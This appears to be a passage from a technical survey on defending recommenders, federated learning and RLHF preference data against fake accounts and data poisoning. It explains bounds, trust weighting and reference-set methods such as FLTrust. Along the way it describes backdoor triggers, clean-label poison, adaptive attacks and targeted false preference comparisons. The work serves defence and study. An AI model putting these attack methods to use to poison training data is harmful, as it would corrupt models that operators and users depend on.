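Some recommendation algorithms give fake accounts less influence than others do, even without an explicit limit. A nearest-neighbour recommender predicts a user's rating from the ratings of the most similar users. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) compares this approach with algorithms it calls linear, which learn a probability distribution over users' tastes. The distribution a linear algorithm learns from honest and fake accounts together is an average of the distributions it would learn from each group alone, weighted by each group's share of the accounts.

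Suppose that a share r of the rows is fake. The honest distribution then has a weight of 1 − r in the mixture, so the mixture gives any sequence of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest data alone would have given it. Over the whole sequence, the two sets of predictions can therefore differ by at most ln(1/(1 − r)), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This total doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If the user rates n films, the average distortion per prediction is at most

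(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Each honest rating a user gives is evidence about which part of the mixture describes them, so the fake part counts for less and less. In the running example, where r is 0.02, the formula implies that the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction over a user's first 20 ratings is at most 0.09 stars on a five-star scale.

With nearest-neighbour algorithms, the distortion from fake rows does not necessarily shrink as a new user supplies more ratings, because a fake row that agrees with honest users on everything they have rated remains similar to them. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which half of the rows were fake and the distortion never shrank.

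They also tested the algorithms on film ratings from Netflix, with 4,000 honest users and enough fake ones to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the data. The fake users promoted half of the films. A linear algorithm and one that becomes approximately linear with enough data both stayed within the theoretical limit. The nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it and also made the least accurate predictions for users with long histories. None of the three was as accurate as Netflix's own system, but the researchers had not tried to maximise their accuracy.

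The result does not directly transfer to a neural recommender, which generally doesn't learn a weighted average of this kind. The limit also applies to the average over many predictions, so, like the PORE guarantee, it offers little protection against a seller who wants to promote a single product.

### Differential privacy

Researchers designed differential privacy to stop anyone learning much about one person from a published result. It requires random noise, which the operator can add during training or to the finished model. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

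P(M(D′) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D) is in S)

Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε is 0.1. The set S could contain all the models that misclassify a particular photograph, or all those with a particular backdoor. The definition therefore covers rare triggers, unlike guarantees about average error, and it applies to any type of model.

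Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, worked out how differential privacy's protection weakens as the attacker poisons more records. Each record the attacker changes multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose clean data would produce a bad model once in 1,000 training runs, and ε is 0.1. With 20 poisoned records, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so the probability is at most 0.74%. With 50 records, the limit is 15%. With 70 or more, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. A smaller ε would protect against more poisoned records, but it requires more noise and usually makes the model less accurate.

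Ma and colleagues measure an attack's success by how far the trained model is, on average, from what the attacker wants. To halve that distance when ε is 0.1, an attacker must poison at least seven records. Many private training methods satisfy only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Under this definition, the proof does not rule out complete success for an attacker who poisons enough records.

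In experiments on small datasets, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records made a private model rate a bad wine much more highly. The attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit allows, either because the limit is too pessimistic or because better attacks exist.

Ma and colleagues count records, but each of an attacker's accounts may supply many. If the 20 fake accounts in the running example submit 100 ratings each, k is 2,000, and a guarantee with ε = 0.1 per rating no longer gives a useful limit. The operator should instead define D and D′ as datasets that differ in everything one contributor supplied. The derivation is the same, but k now counts accounts, so with ε = 0.1 per account, the factor for the 20 accounts is again 7.4.

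This reduces accuracy, because 100 ratings together can change a model far more than one can, so hiding their effect takes more noise. An operator who wants ε = 0.1 per account could cap each account at 100 ratings and use ε = 0.001 per rating, since 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Lowering the cap would reduce the noise required but discard data from the most active users. Lipschitz resilience already applies to whole contributors, since it is defined by the effect of removing all of a voter's scores at once. Allouah and colleagues point out that adding noise in proportion to L makes any voting system with this property differentially private.

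### When poisoned data are as dangerous as made-up updates

In one class of federated learning systems, an attacker who can only feed false data to a device that runs the proper program is not much weaker than one who can send made-up updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved this.

In these systems, each user has a personal model and the server keeps a shared one. Training minimises the sum of the users' losses, plus a penalty for the distance between each personal model and the shared one. The theorem has four conditions:

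- Each user's loss is convex.
- A user who supplies enough honest data gets the personal model they prefer, whatever the other users supply.
- The penalty is continuous and grows without limit as the models move apart.
- The server changes the shared model by a constant multiple of the gradients, and the attacker's made-up gradients settle down over time.

Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with made-up gradients if and only if they can bring it as close to that target as they like with fabricated data. This is because a user with enough data can obtain any personal model, including one that produces the harmful gradient.

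Checking that every device ran the proper program therefore protects a server less than it might seem to, because an attacker with poisoned data would pass the check. But the theorem assumes the attacker can supply as many records as they need, so a cap on records per contributor could still help.

The equivalence also means that limits proved for hostile gradients apply to poisoned data. No method can give a useful guarantee when half or more of the users are hostile. If F of N users are hostile, no method can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the average of the honest users' preferred models than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between any two of those models. For 20 fake accounts among 1,000 users, that is about 2% of the largest distance. This distance grows as honest users disagree more, which gives an attacker more room to shift the shared model.

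Another defence that transfers is to penalise the plain distance between each user's model and the shared model, rather than the squared distance. Under the squared penalty, a user's pull on the shared model grows with the distance, so a single attacker can move the model anywhere. The plain penalty puts a fixed limit on each user's pull. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, with one attacker sending hostile gradients and ten honest users who each had 6,000 images. The attacker took over the shared model under the squared penalty but failed under the plain one. The limit also applies to poisoned data, because data can affect the shared model only through the gradient.

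The proof covers linear and logistic regression but not the training of whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters. The theory also applies to fine-tuning only the last layer of a network, if the attacker can produce inputs with whatever internal representation the attack requires.

### When honest contributors differ

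Medians and trimmed means work best when honest contributors send similar updates. If only one contributor writes in Welsh, their phone's update may differ from the others as much as a poisoned one would, and discounting it would make the model worse at Welsh.

In such cases the ordinary mean can be the better choice, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, showed for an attacker who can only change labels. The hostile devices in their study run the proper program on real inputs, which limits how far their gradients can stray. Let δ be the share of devices with false labels, and ξ the largest distance between an honest device's gradient and the honest average. When honest devices differ so much that false labels stray about as far as honest data do, the remaining training error is at most a constant times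 the following amounts:

| Rule for combining updates | Limit on the error | With δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.010ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016ξ² |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.100ξ² |

Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a central estimate. Peng and colleagues proved that no rule that treats all devices alike can improve on the mean's δ²ξ² error bound by more than a constant factor.

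They then trained small image classifiers on ten devices, one of which had false labels. When each honest device held images of only one class, the mean gave the most accurate models, though none of the rules matched the accuracy of training without an attack. When every device had a similar mixture of images, the mean was the worst rule for a simple digit classifier and about as good as most of the others for neural networks. These tests used only ten devices and small models, so they are weak evidence about systems with thousands of phones or about large language models.

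These results don't conflict with the equivalence theorem, because the theorem assumes an attacker who can invent inputs as well as labels and supply any amount of data, and Peng and colleagues' attacker can do neither. An operator who chooses the mean because honest users differ therefore needs to be able to rule out made-up updates, since a single device that sends them can control the result.

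## Weighting contributors by track record or by who vouches for them

If the same limit on influence applies to everyone, an account opened this morning can have as much influence as one that has given useful ratings for ten years. A limit low enough to be safe against new accounts also discards much of what the best contributors know. The operator can instead give each contributor a trust weight, a number that scales how much their data count in learning. Contributors can earn a higher weight through good conduct or receive one because people the operator already trusts vouch for them.

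### Earning influence by improving predictions

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), borrow an idea from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose depending on whether their trades move the price in the right direction. Their method, the Influence Limiter, works on top of an ordinary recommender and protects one target user at a time, meaning the person who receives the recommendations. For each target user, every other account has an allowance, which is the most harm its next rating may do. The allowance starts at c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the most damage the operator will accept from all of them together. The method then repeats four steps:

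1. When an account rates an item, calculate how far the rating would move the prediction for the target user.
2. Shrink that movement if necessary, so that it cannot add more error than the account's allowance.
3. When the target user later rates the item, compare the prediction's error just before and just after the account's rating.
4. If the rating reduced the error, add the reduction to the account's allowance. If it increased the error, subtract the increase.

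Suppose the operator in the running example sets n = 20 and c = 1, and measures the error on each item from 0 to 1. Every account starts with an allowance of 0.05. If an account's first rating reduces the error by 0.03, its allowance rises to 0.08. If its next rating does as much harm as possible, the allowance falls to zero and the account has no influence left. The account has increased the error by 0.08 and reduced it by 0.03, so the net harm is 0.05.

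The same calculation gives the general guarantee. An account's allowance is always c/n plus the good it has done minus the harm, and step 2 keeps this from falling below zero. Therefore

harm − good ≤ c/n

for each account, and n accounts together can do a net harm of at most n × c/n = c. In the example, this is as much error as getting one item completely wrong. The proof doesn't assume that most raters are honest. But the limit applies separately to each target user, so an attacker could do up to c of damage to every person on the platform.

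A fixed limit such as Lipschitz resilience caps the harm an account can do to any single item. The Influence Limiter instead caps an account's total net harm, so a reliable rater's influence can keep growing. A rater who wants the most influence therefore does best by rating honestly.

### What this protection costs honest raters

Honest newcomers start with the same small allowance as fake accounts, so the system ignores much of the information in their early ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each honest rater, across everything they rate, is at most of order log(n/c).

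The burden grows this slowly because the allowance can compound. An account with little influence can make only small improvements and so earns little, but each gain lets it earn more next time. Growing from c/n to 1 takes about log₂(n/c) doublings. With c = 1, that is about four doublings to withstand 20 fake accounts and about 14 to withstand 20,000, so a thousandfold increase in accounts adds only about ten.

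No other method can do much better. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that any recommender with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random, because some of these will look well informed by luck. If 1,024 accounts guess by coin toss whether the target user will like each film, on average one will get the first ten right. With about a million accounts, on average one will get the first 20 right. The more fake accounts there may be, the longer the system has to wait before it can tell an informed rater from a lucky one.

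The information the system must discard grows without limit as n does, so no useful recommender can resist an unlimited number of fake accounts. A recommender that ignored all ratings would resist them perfectly, but its recommendations would be useless. An operator who uses a track record still needs something that makes identities hard or expensive to obtain. That barrier need not be high, because a tenfold error in estimating n adds only three or four doublings.

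### Guarantees for every group of honest users at once

Honest users can disagree. Parents looking for children's films and horror fans will give each other poor advice, and a system that trusts only one group will fail the other. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a system whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, without the operator having to identify the groups.

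In each round, two users can interact, for example by trading, and the system recommends whether they should. If they interact, each gains or loses at most ρ. The system keeps a table with a probability for every pair of users, starting at 1, so at first it lets everybody interact. After each interaction, a learning algorithm adjusts the whole table. A film or restaurant can take the place of one user, so the method also covers recommendations.

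Christiano compares a group's total gain with what its members would have gained by always interacting with one another and never with anybody else. With N users and an average of k rounds per user, the group falls short of this by at most a constant times ρNk^(2/3), however the dishonest users behave. Each dishonest user therefore adds about ρk^(2/3) to the group's possible loss. Christiano also proved that no system can reduce the loss per dishonest user below the order of ρk^(1/2), because the group must take some losses to identify dishonest users.

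For the 980 honest users in the running example, the limit over 1,000 rounds each is about 102ρ per person, or a tenth of ρ per round. Over 8,000 rounds each, it falls to about a twentieth of ρ per round. But if 8,820 fake accounts joined instead of 20, the limit over 1,000 rounds would be 1,000ρ per person, which is no protection. These figures leave out constants. The system assumes that users can verify one another's identities. It also can only accept or reject opportunities, so it could approve a decent film when a much better one was available.

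Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied a related problem in which users choose which of many experts to follow. After each choice, the user learns how well every expert would have done and can post these results publicly, but fake accounts can post false results. The algorithm therefore has each expert learn which users to advise, so an expert who suits one group can keep advising it even if other accounts report terrible results.

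The table uses Christiano's formulas to compare how much an honest user loses while learning which expert is best for their group. It assumes a million experts, 980 honest users who make 100 decisions each, and fake accounts that take part as often as honest users. It again leaves out constants.

| Situation | Approximate loss per honest user |
|---|---|
| Each user learns alone | 37 |
| Honest users share results and know who is honest | 1.2 |
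| Christiano's algorithm with 20 fake accounts | 3 |
| Christiano's algorithm with 8,820 fake accounts | 15 |

Sharing can still help when 90% of the accounts are fake, which a median or trimmed mean could not achieve. But the guarantee depends on seeing how every expert would have performed, and someone who watches one recommended film doesn't learn whether they would have enjoyed the others.

### Passing on trust through vouches

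Vouching can work without any record of a contributor's conduct. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring system behind Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Tournesol pre-assigns a trust of 1 to users who confirm an email address at an organisation that restricts who can have one, and everyone else starts at 0. A World Health Organization address would count, but a Proton Mail address would not, because anybody can open several.

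Users can then vouch for each other, and an algorithm called LipschiTrust calculates everyone's trust:

trust = min(1, pre-assigned trust + 0.8 × trust received through vouches)

A person who vouches for m others passes 1/(m + 5) of their own trust to each, multiplied by the factor of 0.8. If a fully trusted user vouches for five people, each receives 0.8 × 1/10 = 0.08. The extra 5 keeps people from becoming reluctant to vouch. Without it, vouching for a second person would halve the first person's share instead of reducing it from 1/6 to 1/7.

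Hoang and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can achieve by vouching. Removing all of a user's vouches changes the total trust in the system by at most

0.8/(1 − 0.8) × the user's own trust without those vouches

For a user with trust 0.1, this is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. At most 80% of the trust survives each step, so the user can pass on 0.08, the people who receive it can pass on 0.064, and so on, which adds up to 0.4. The limit is the same whether the user vouches for 20 fake accounts or 20,000, and whether or not those accounts vouch for one another. Accounts with no chain of vouches from a pre-trusted user have no trust. According to Hoang and colleagues, EigenTrust, the older method that inspired LipschiTrust, and its variants do not limit a single user's influence in this way.

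Ignoring untrusted users would exclude many honest newcomers, so Solidago gives them a small vote. For each video, it adds up the trust of the users who have compared it. It then allows less trusted users extra votes totalling 2 plus 10% of that sum. If 30 fully trusted users have compared a video publicly, the extra votes come to 5. Twenty fake accounts with no trust would get 0.25 votes each, and 2,000 would get 0.0025 each.

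This also protects videos that few people have compared. If only fake accounts have compared a video, they have 2 votes between them. Solidago also uses a Lipschitz limit when it combines scores, so those 2 votes can move the video's score at most about 20 points from zero on a scale from −100 to 100. The drawback is that honest newcomers share the extra votes with the fake accounts, so an attacker who adds 2,000 accounts leaves the newcomers with almost no influence.

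Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. A year later, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of over 35,000 videos. This use shows that the method is practical on a modest server, but it is little evidence of how well the method withstands attack. A vouch is evidence only that an account belongs to a real person whom somebody knows, and that person could still be paid to promote a video.

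### Trust scores in federated learning

In federated learning, a server receives updates from many devices over many rounds, so it can keep a record of each device. But no target user later reveals whether an update was good. In *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the server tests the devices instead. It slightly changes the direction of a device's previous update, sends it back as if it were the combined update from all devices, and checks how the device responds.

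An honest device should keep pulling the model towards its own data, even if those are unusual. Yan and colleagues argue that a malicious device's response should vary more, because the attacker calculates it from other devices' updates. The server gives each response an abnormality value, which is positive when the response's direction conflicts with the test update and higher when the response is large.

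Each device starts with a trust score of 1. Each time the server flags a device as suspicious, it deducts 0.1 times the device's abnormality value, so a device with an abnormality of 1 each time would reach zero after ten detections. The server excludes any device whose score reaches zero. A device can raise its score only after a period of good behaviour, such as ten consecutive rounds. When the server combines updates, it weights each device in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. A device with a score just above zero therefore still has about 37% of the weight of a device with a score of 1.

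In 2023 tests on CIFAR-10, 10 of 50 devices were malicious. Without an attack, a plain average gave 66% accuracy. Under an attack tailored to the server's method, RECESS kept accuracy at 60%. The next best defence, FLTrust, which compares updates with a small trusted dataset, kept it at 46%, and the median kept it at 30%. Against a different attack, a trimmed mean did better than RECESS, with 64% accuracy compared with 61%.

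The argument for RECESS is weaker when devices run the proper program on poisoned data. Like an honest device, such a device pulls consistently towards its own data, so there is less reason to expect its responses to reveal the poisoning. Yan and colleagues also focused on attacks that reduce overall accuracy, and excluded attackers who add fake devices, which they consider unrealistic. They suggest adding a median or a similar rule if attackers do add them. An operator whose server cannot distinguish a real phone from a program imitating one would need to consider that suggestion seriously, since every new fake device starts with a score of 1.

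### Attackers who behave well first

An attacker can contribute honestly until an account has earned trust, then use that trust to do harm. The Influence Limiter handles this by subtracting any harm the account does from the credit it earned for earlier good contributions. The target user's net loss stays within c, however long the attacker waits.

But the accounts can improve predictions for some items and corrupt them for others. Suppose each of the 20 fake accounts has improved predictions about various films by a total of 0.2. Each now has an allowance of 0.25, and together they have 5, enough to make the predictions for five products completely wrong. The user's net loss is only 1, because the accounts had already improved predictions by 4. A seller who cares only about those five products still gets everything they wanted. An operator could address this by adding a limit for each item.

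Resnick and Sami also note that their method counts only the immediate change a rating makes to a prediction. A rating can also mislead the recommender when it processes later ratings, and an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm can exploit this. They leave a defence against such indirect effects to future work.

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) restricts when accounts can gain trust, to counter attackers who try to build it up. The system recommends items that are either good or bad, such as news stories, and users report whether they liked what they chose. When an item turns out to be good, the accounts that voted for it can gain trust, but only if the user wasn't already getting enough help from accounts they trust. An attacker therefore can't accumulate trust by agreeing with recommendations that the user would have received anyway.

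Yu and colleagues proved that the expected number of bad recommendations a user follows is at most of order D × log M. M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one item, and D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes together cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%. D is often small because a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes. The bound holds however many fake accounts appear over time, but it still grows with the number voting on each item, so it is consistent with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result.

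Yu and colleagues used a year of votes from the news site Digg to calculate that about 12% of recommendations would be bad under the worst attack. They assumed up to 10 billion fake voters per item, against an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to about 6% if the user had been on the system for a day before the attack, and 4% after a month. An early record of honest votes therefore helps the user a lot, even though an attacker could have been building trust during the same period.

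Christiano's guarantees also cover attackers who change their behaviour, because the guarantees hold whatever dishonest users do and whenever they do it. LipschiTrust avoids the problem differently, because making honest comparisons earns an attacker no trust unless it persuades somebody to vouch for them. But bad conduct doesn't reduce trust either, so someone has to withdraw the attacker's vouches or pre-assigned trust.

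RECESS gives no comparable limit on total harm. Trust scores recover slowly, which makes alternating between good and bad behaviour less effective, but lowering a device's score after an attack does not undo the harmful update. The published algorithm also sets no upper limit on the trust score. Because weight grows exponentially with the score, a device at 3 counts about seven times as much as one at 1, so a patient attacker could gain more influence than a newcomer.

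### Which systems can keep a useful track record

A track record is useful if contributors keep the same identity, if something later reveals whether each contribution helped, and if contributions arrive one after another, so that the operator can act on earlier results. Recommenders meet all three conditions fairly well, but other systems often don't:

| System | Lasting identities | Feedback on contributions | Contributions in sequence |
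|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Yes, while accounts last | Yes, when the target user rates the item | Yes |
| Labelled-image dataset | Only if the dataset keeps each uploader's name | Only on the labels, if somebody checks them | Usually not |
| Federated learning | Yes, if devices register | Indirect, through tests | Yes |
| Preference data from paid raters | Yes, though one person may hold several accounts | Only on questions with a known answer | Yes, if training happens in rounds |
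| Web crawl | Weak, because domains change hands | Almost none | Not within one training run |

The order in which ratings arrive affects how much influence an account can have. If an account rates 50 items before the target user has rated any of them, the Influence Limiter would have to divide the account's allowance among all 50 to keep its guarantee, because the account could be wrong about every one. A dataset that arrives all at once is an extreme case, since every contributor remains a newcomer until training is over.

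The owner of a labelled-image dataset could build a track record for each contributor by accepting small batches and having experts check the labels before accepting more. This would catch careless uploaders and those who give false labels, but not clean-label poison, in which the labels are correct, so an attacker using it would gain trust with each batch. To find out whether an image helped, the owner would have to train the model with and without it, and even then the accuracy figures would not reveal a backdoor.

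Federated learning is a better fit, but a server may see each device too rarely to judge it. One of Yan and colleagues' datasets has 3,400 devices, of which 60 take part in each of 1,500 rounds. If the server chose them at random, each device would appear about 26 times. A device would need about 570 rounds to make ten good appearances, so most scores might change little before training ended.

A track record helps little with a web crawl, because a domain doesn't reliably identify a contributor and the developer can't tell which pages improved the model. Vouching could work better because it doesn't require feedback on contributions or need them to arrive in sequence. LipschiTrust resembles PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links between them, and a developer could in principle start from some trusted sites and treat links as vouches. However, people also link to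 pages they disagree with, expired domains keep their incoming links, and a comment on a trusted site would inherit the site's trust.

### Weighting the people who compare a language model's answers

Companies that pay people to compare answers know which account made each comparison, so they could weight raters by their record, but they have not always done so. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they had not filtered workers by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, apart from banning a few who supplied very poor data.

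The main difficulty is feedback. If two answers are both polite and accurate, nothing happens later to reveal which was better. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, therefore consider questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether a road was congested at 5:20 pm. Workers give the probability that one answer is right, and the platform later checks it, for example against road sensors. It then updates each worker's weight:

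new weight = old weight × (1 − a × average squared error)

where a is a small number that sets how quickly weights fall. The squared error rewards honesty. A worker who believes that a road is congested with a probability of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.40 if they exaggerate and report 1.

Hao and Duan proved that, over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total error exceeds the best worker's by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). The bound holds even if some workers lie, as long as the comparison is with the most accurate reports, so it also limits the harm from a worker who turns hostile after years of good service.

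The limit takes a long time to become useful. With ten workers and weekly rounds, which Hao and Duan mention as a possible schedule, it takes about three years for the guaranteed excess to fall below 0.25 per round, which is the error from answering "50%" to every question. The guarantee is a worst case, and in their experiments the most accurate worker's share of the influence rose above 90%. But Hao and Duan point out that ordinary paid rating tasks lack this kind of checking, so the method doesn't transfer to most preference data.

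Without known answers, operators usually have to judge raters by how well they agree with one another. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the quality of the items and the competence of the raters together. In their model, the probability that a rater prefers item A to item B is

σ(competence × (quality of A − quality of B))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A competence of 1 describes a good rater, 0 someone who chooses at random, and −1 someone who reverses every preference. The algorithm can learn from reversed preferences too, by turning them back around.

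They tested this on about 250,000 comparisons of photographs, in which 4,091 workers had judged who looked older. When they added simulated bad raters, up to 44% of the total, methods that estimated each rater's competence held up best, while those that treated all raters alike became much less accurate. Weighting made little difference without the added raters: the new method was 79.2% accurate and the simplest one 79.0%.

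The method still depends on most raters being honest. If every quality and every competence changed sign, the formula would give exactly the same probabilities, so it is impossible to tell from the comparisons alone which raters are honest. Hao and Duan proved a related weakness in common methods of estimating reliability from agreement. Strategic workers can exploit it by siding with the majority. Shejole and colleagues leave to future work the design of robust methods for training language models.

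Chatbot users are harder to assess than paid raters because they write their own questions, so the operator can't insert test questions with known answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users will choose each about half the time. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, they will choose it about 14 times in 20, compared with 10 for someone clicking at random. Chance often causes differences of two or three, so the operator needs a long history for each user. An attentive user with unusual tastes may also look careless.

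Other proposals do not use agreement between raters in this way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to people whose answers are inconsistent, but an attacker can answer consistently. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison instead of each rater, and can reverse a comparison that seems wrong. This method doesn't require lasting identities, but it assumes that most comparisons are reliable.

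All of these methods work better against careless raters than against a rater with one particular aim. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that people may misreport their preferences to steer the model towards their own beliefs and goals. Suppose each of the 20 fake accounts makes 1,000 comparisons and lies only in the ten that mention a certain company. Each account is honest 99% of the time and would get nearly full weight. But together they supply 200 false comparisons about the company, and if honest raters have supplied only 100, the false ones are in the majority. To catch this, the operator would need to judge raters separately on each topic, but few raters will have made enough comparisons on any one topic for that.

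## Weighting data by comparison with a small trusted set

An operator who judges raters by how well they agree with one another has to assume that most of them are honest. The operator could drop that assumption by checking raters against some comparisons of their own, because honest raters would tend to match those comparisons even if most raters were dishonest. This trusted set can be small, often about 100 records, but it must be free of poisoned data and must represent the task the system will perform. The second condition is harder to check, because an operator can guard 100 records but may not know what is missing from them.

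### Balancing distance against sample size

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, developed a method that gives each source of data a single trust weight. It has three steps:

1. For each source i, measure its distance dᵢ from the reference set. This is the largest gap, over all the models the operator might choose, between a model's error on the source and its error on the reference set.
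2. Choose the weights wᵢ, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, that minimise the objective below, where mᵢ is the number of records from source i.
3. Train a model on all the sources, multiplying each source's average error by its weight.

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

When there are two classes, the operator can estimate the distance by flipping all the source's labels, adding the reference set with its labels unchanged, and training a classifier on the mixture. A classifier that fits both parts well predicts the reference set's labels but gets most of the source's original labels wrong, so the two datasets must differ.

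The objective is the average distance from the reference set plus a penalty for relying on too few records. If N sources supply m records each and get equal weights, the penalty is λ/√(Nm), so it falls as the total number of records rises. The operator chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, by testing several values on held-back parts of the reference set.

Suppose λ is 1, and the reference set and two outside sources, A and B, each contain 100 records. The reference set counts as a source with distance 0, A has a distance of 0.05, and B has a distance of 0.40.

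| Weights (reference set, A, B) | Average distance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.150 | 0.058 | 0.208 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.096 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.015 | 0.076 | 0.091 |

The best weights are close to those in the last row. Source A differs slightly from the reference set, but it has enough extra records to be worth including. Source B is too different to get any weight. With λ = 10, B would get about 18% of the weight, and as λ grows further, the weights approach each source's share of the records.

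A source's weight also depends on how many records it supplies. If A supplied 10,000 records instead of 100, its weight would rise from about 30% to about 93%. An attacker who can keep their data close to the reference set therefore gains influence by sending more of it, unless the operator caps the number of records per source.

Konstantinov and Lampert derived the objective from an upper bound on the model's error on the real task. Unlike the later result on data grouped by source, this bound does not require most sources to be honest. It assumes that each source draws its records independently from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who tailors records to the other sources' data. It also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, but the method chooses them after seeing the data.

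They first tested the method by predicting whether reviews of 957 Amazon products were positive. Each product in turn supplied a reference set of 100 reviews, and each of the other products served as an outside source of 100 reviews. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference set alone and 31.2% for pooling all the reviews. The outside reviews were genuine but less relevant, so this experiment did not test the method against poisoning.

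The second test used 37,322 photographs of animals. One group of 500 photographs was the reference set, and the researchers corrupted some of the 59 other groups, for example by shuffling labels or blurring images. When they corrupted every record in 50 groups, the method clearly outperformed pooling in 468 of 510 comparisons and using the reference set alone in 442. Methods based on medians failed once well over half of the groups were corrupt.

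The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers corrupted only 20% of the records in each bad group. The method then clearly beat pooling in no more than two of 510 comparisons, however many groups were bad. Pooling may have worked well despite such light corruption, but the distance is also insensitive to small amounts of poison. Altering a share p of a source's records changes any model's error rate on that source by at most p, so it adds at most p to the distance. Poisoning 1% of a source therefore increases its distance by at most 0.01. The researchers tested no adaptive attacks, and an attacker who knew the method could hide a little poison in a large and otherwise clean source.

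### Comparing model updates in federated learning

A federated server cannot see the records, so it cannot measure this distance directly. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest sending the reference set to the devices and letting them calculate it, but a hostile device could report a false result unless special hardware checked the calculation. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, avoided the problem by comparing the model updates, which the server receives anyway. In each round:

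1. While the devices train the current model as usual, the server trains it on the reference set, which gives the server an update of its own.
2. For each device, the server calculates the cosine similarity between the device's update and its own. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It replaces any negative similarity with zero. The result is the device's trust score.
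4. It rescales every device's update to the length of its own.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

Suppose two honest devices have similarities of 0.5 and 0.3. One hostile device has a similarity of 0.2 and an update 1,000 times too long, and another has a similarity of −0.6. The device with the negative similarity gets no weight. The other three get 50%, 30% and 20%, and the oversized update is scaled down to the standard length. Scores reset every round, so a device cannot build up trust and exploit it later, as it can when scores accumulate over many rounds.

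In the 2020 tests, the server had 100 clean records, and 20% of the devices were malicious in most experiments. Without an attack, FLTrust had an error rate of 18% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than the 16% for plain averaging. Under an adaptive attack, its error rate rose to 20%, compared with 69% for a trimmed mean, 82% for the median and 90% for plain averaging, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. In the backdoor tests on six datasets, the trigger worked at most 3% of the time with FLTrust. FLTrust also withstood adaptive attacks when 40% to 60% of the devices were malicious.

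Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how far any number of malicious devices can push the model from the best one. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference records. For a million parameters and 100 records, that factor is 100, so the limit would be too loose to help. The proof also requires a bowl-shaped loss, which rules out neural networks, and assumes that the honest devices' data and the reference set come from the same distribution.

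The researchers tested what happens when the reference set is unrepresentative by taking more of it from a single class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where an even mixture has 10% from each class:

| Share of the reference set from one class | No attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

At 60%, the model still works almost normally when nobody attacks it, but the defence has largely failed. An operator who checks accuracy only in the absence of an attack could miss the problem. *XFED* (2026) reports the same weakness on a dataset of purchases, where a more lopsided reference set lowered accuracy and made FLTrust easier to attack. With an even reference set, FLTrust mitigated all the attacks considered there.

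*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports one test in which an attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy from about 55% to about 36%. *FoggyTrust* (2026) extends FLTrust by calculating trust scores within groups of 10 devices instead of across all 100. This helped against made-up updates but not against false labels on two image datasets. Updates from falsely labelled data still look plausible and agree with one another, and a mistaken score has more effect in a group of 10.

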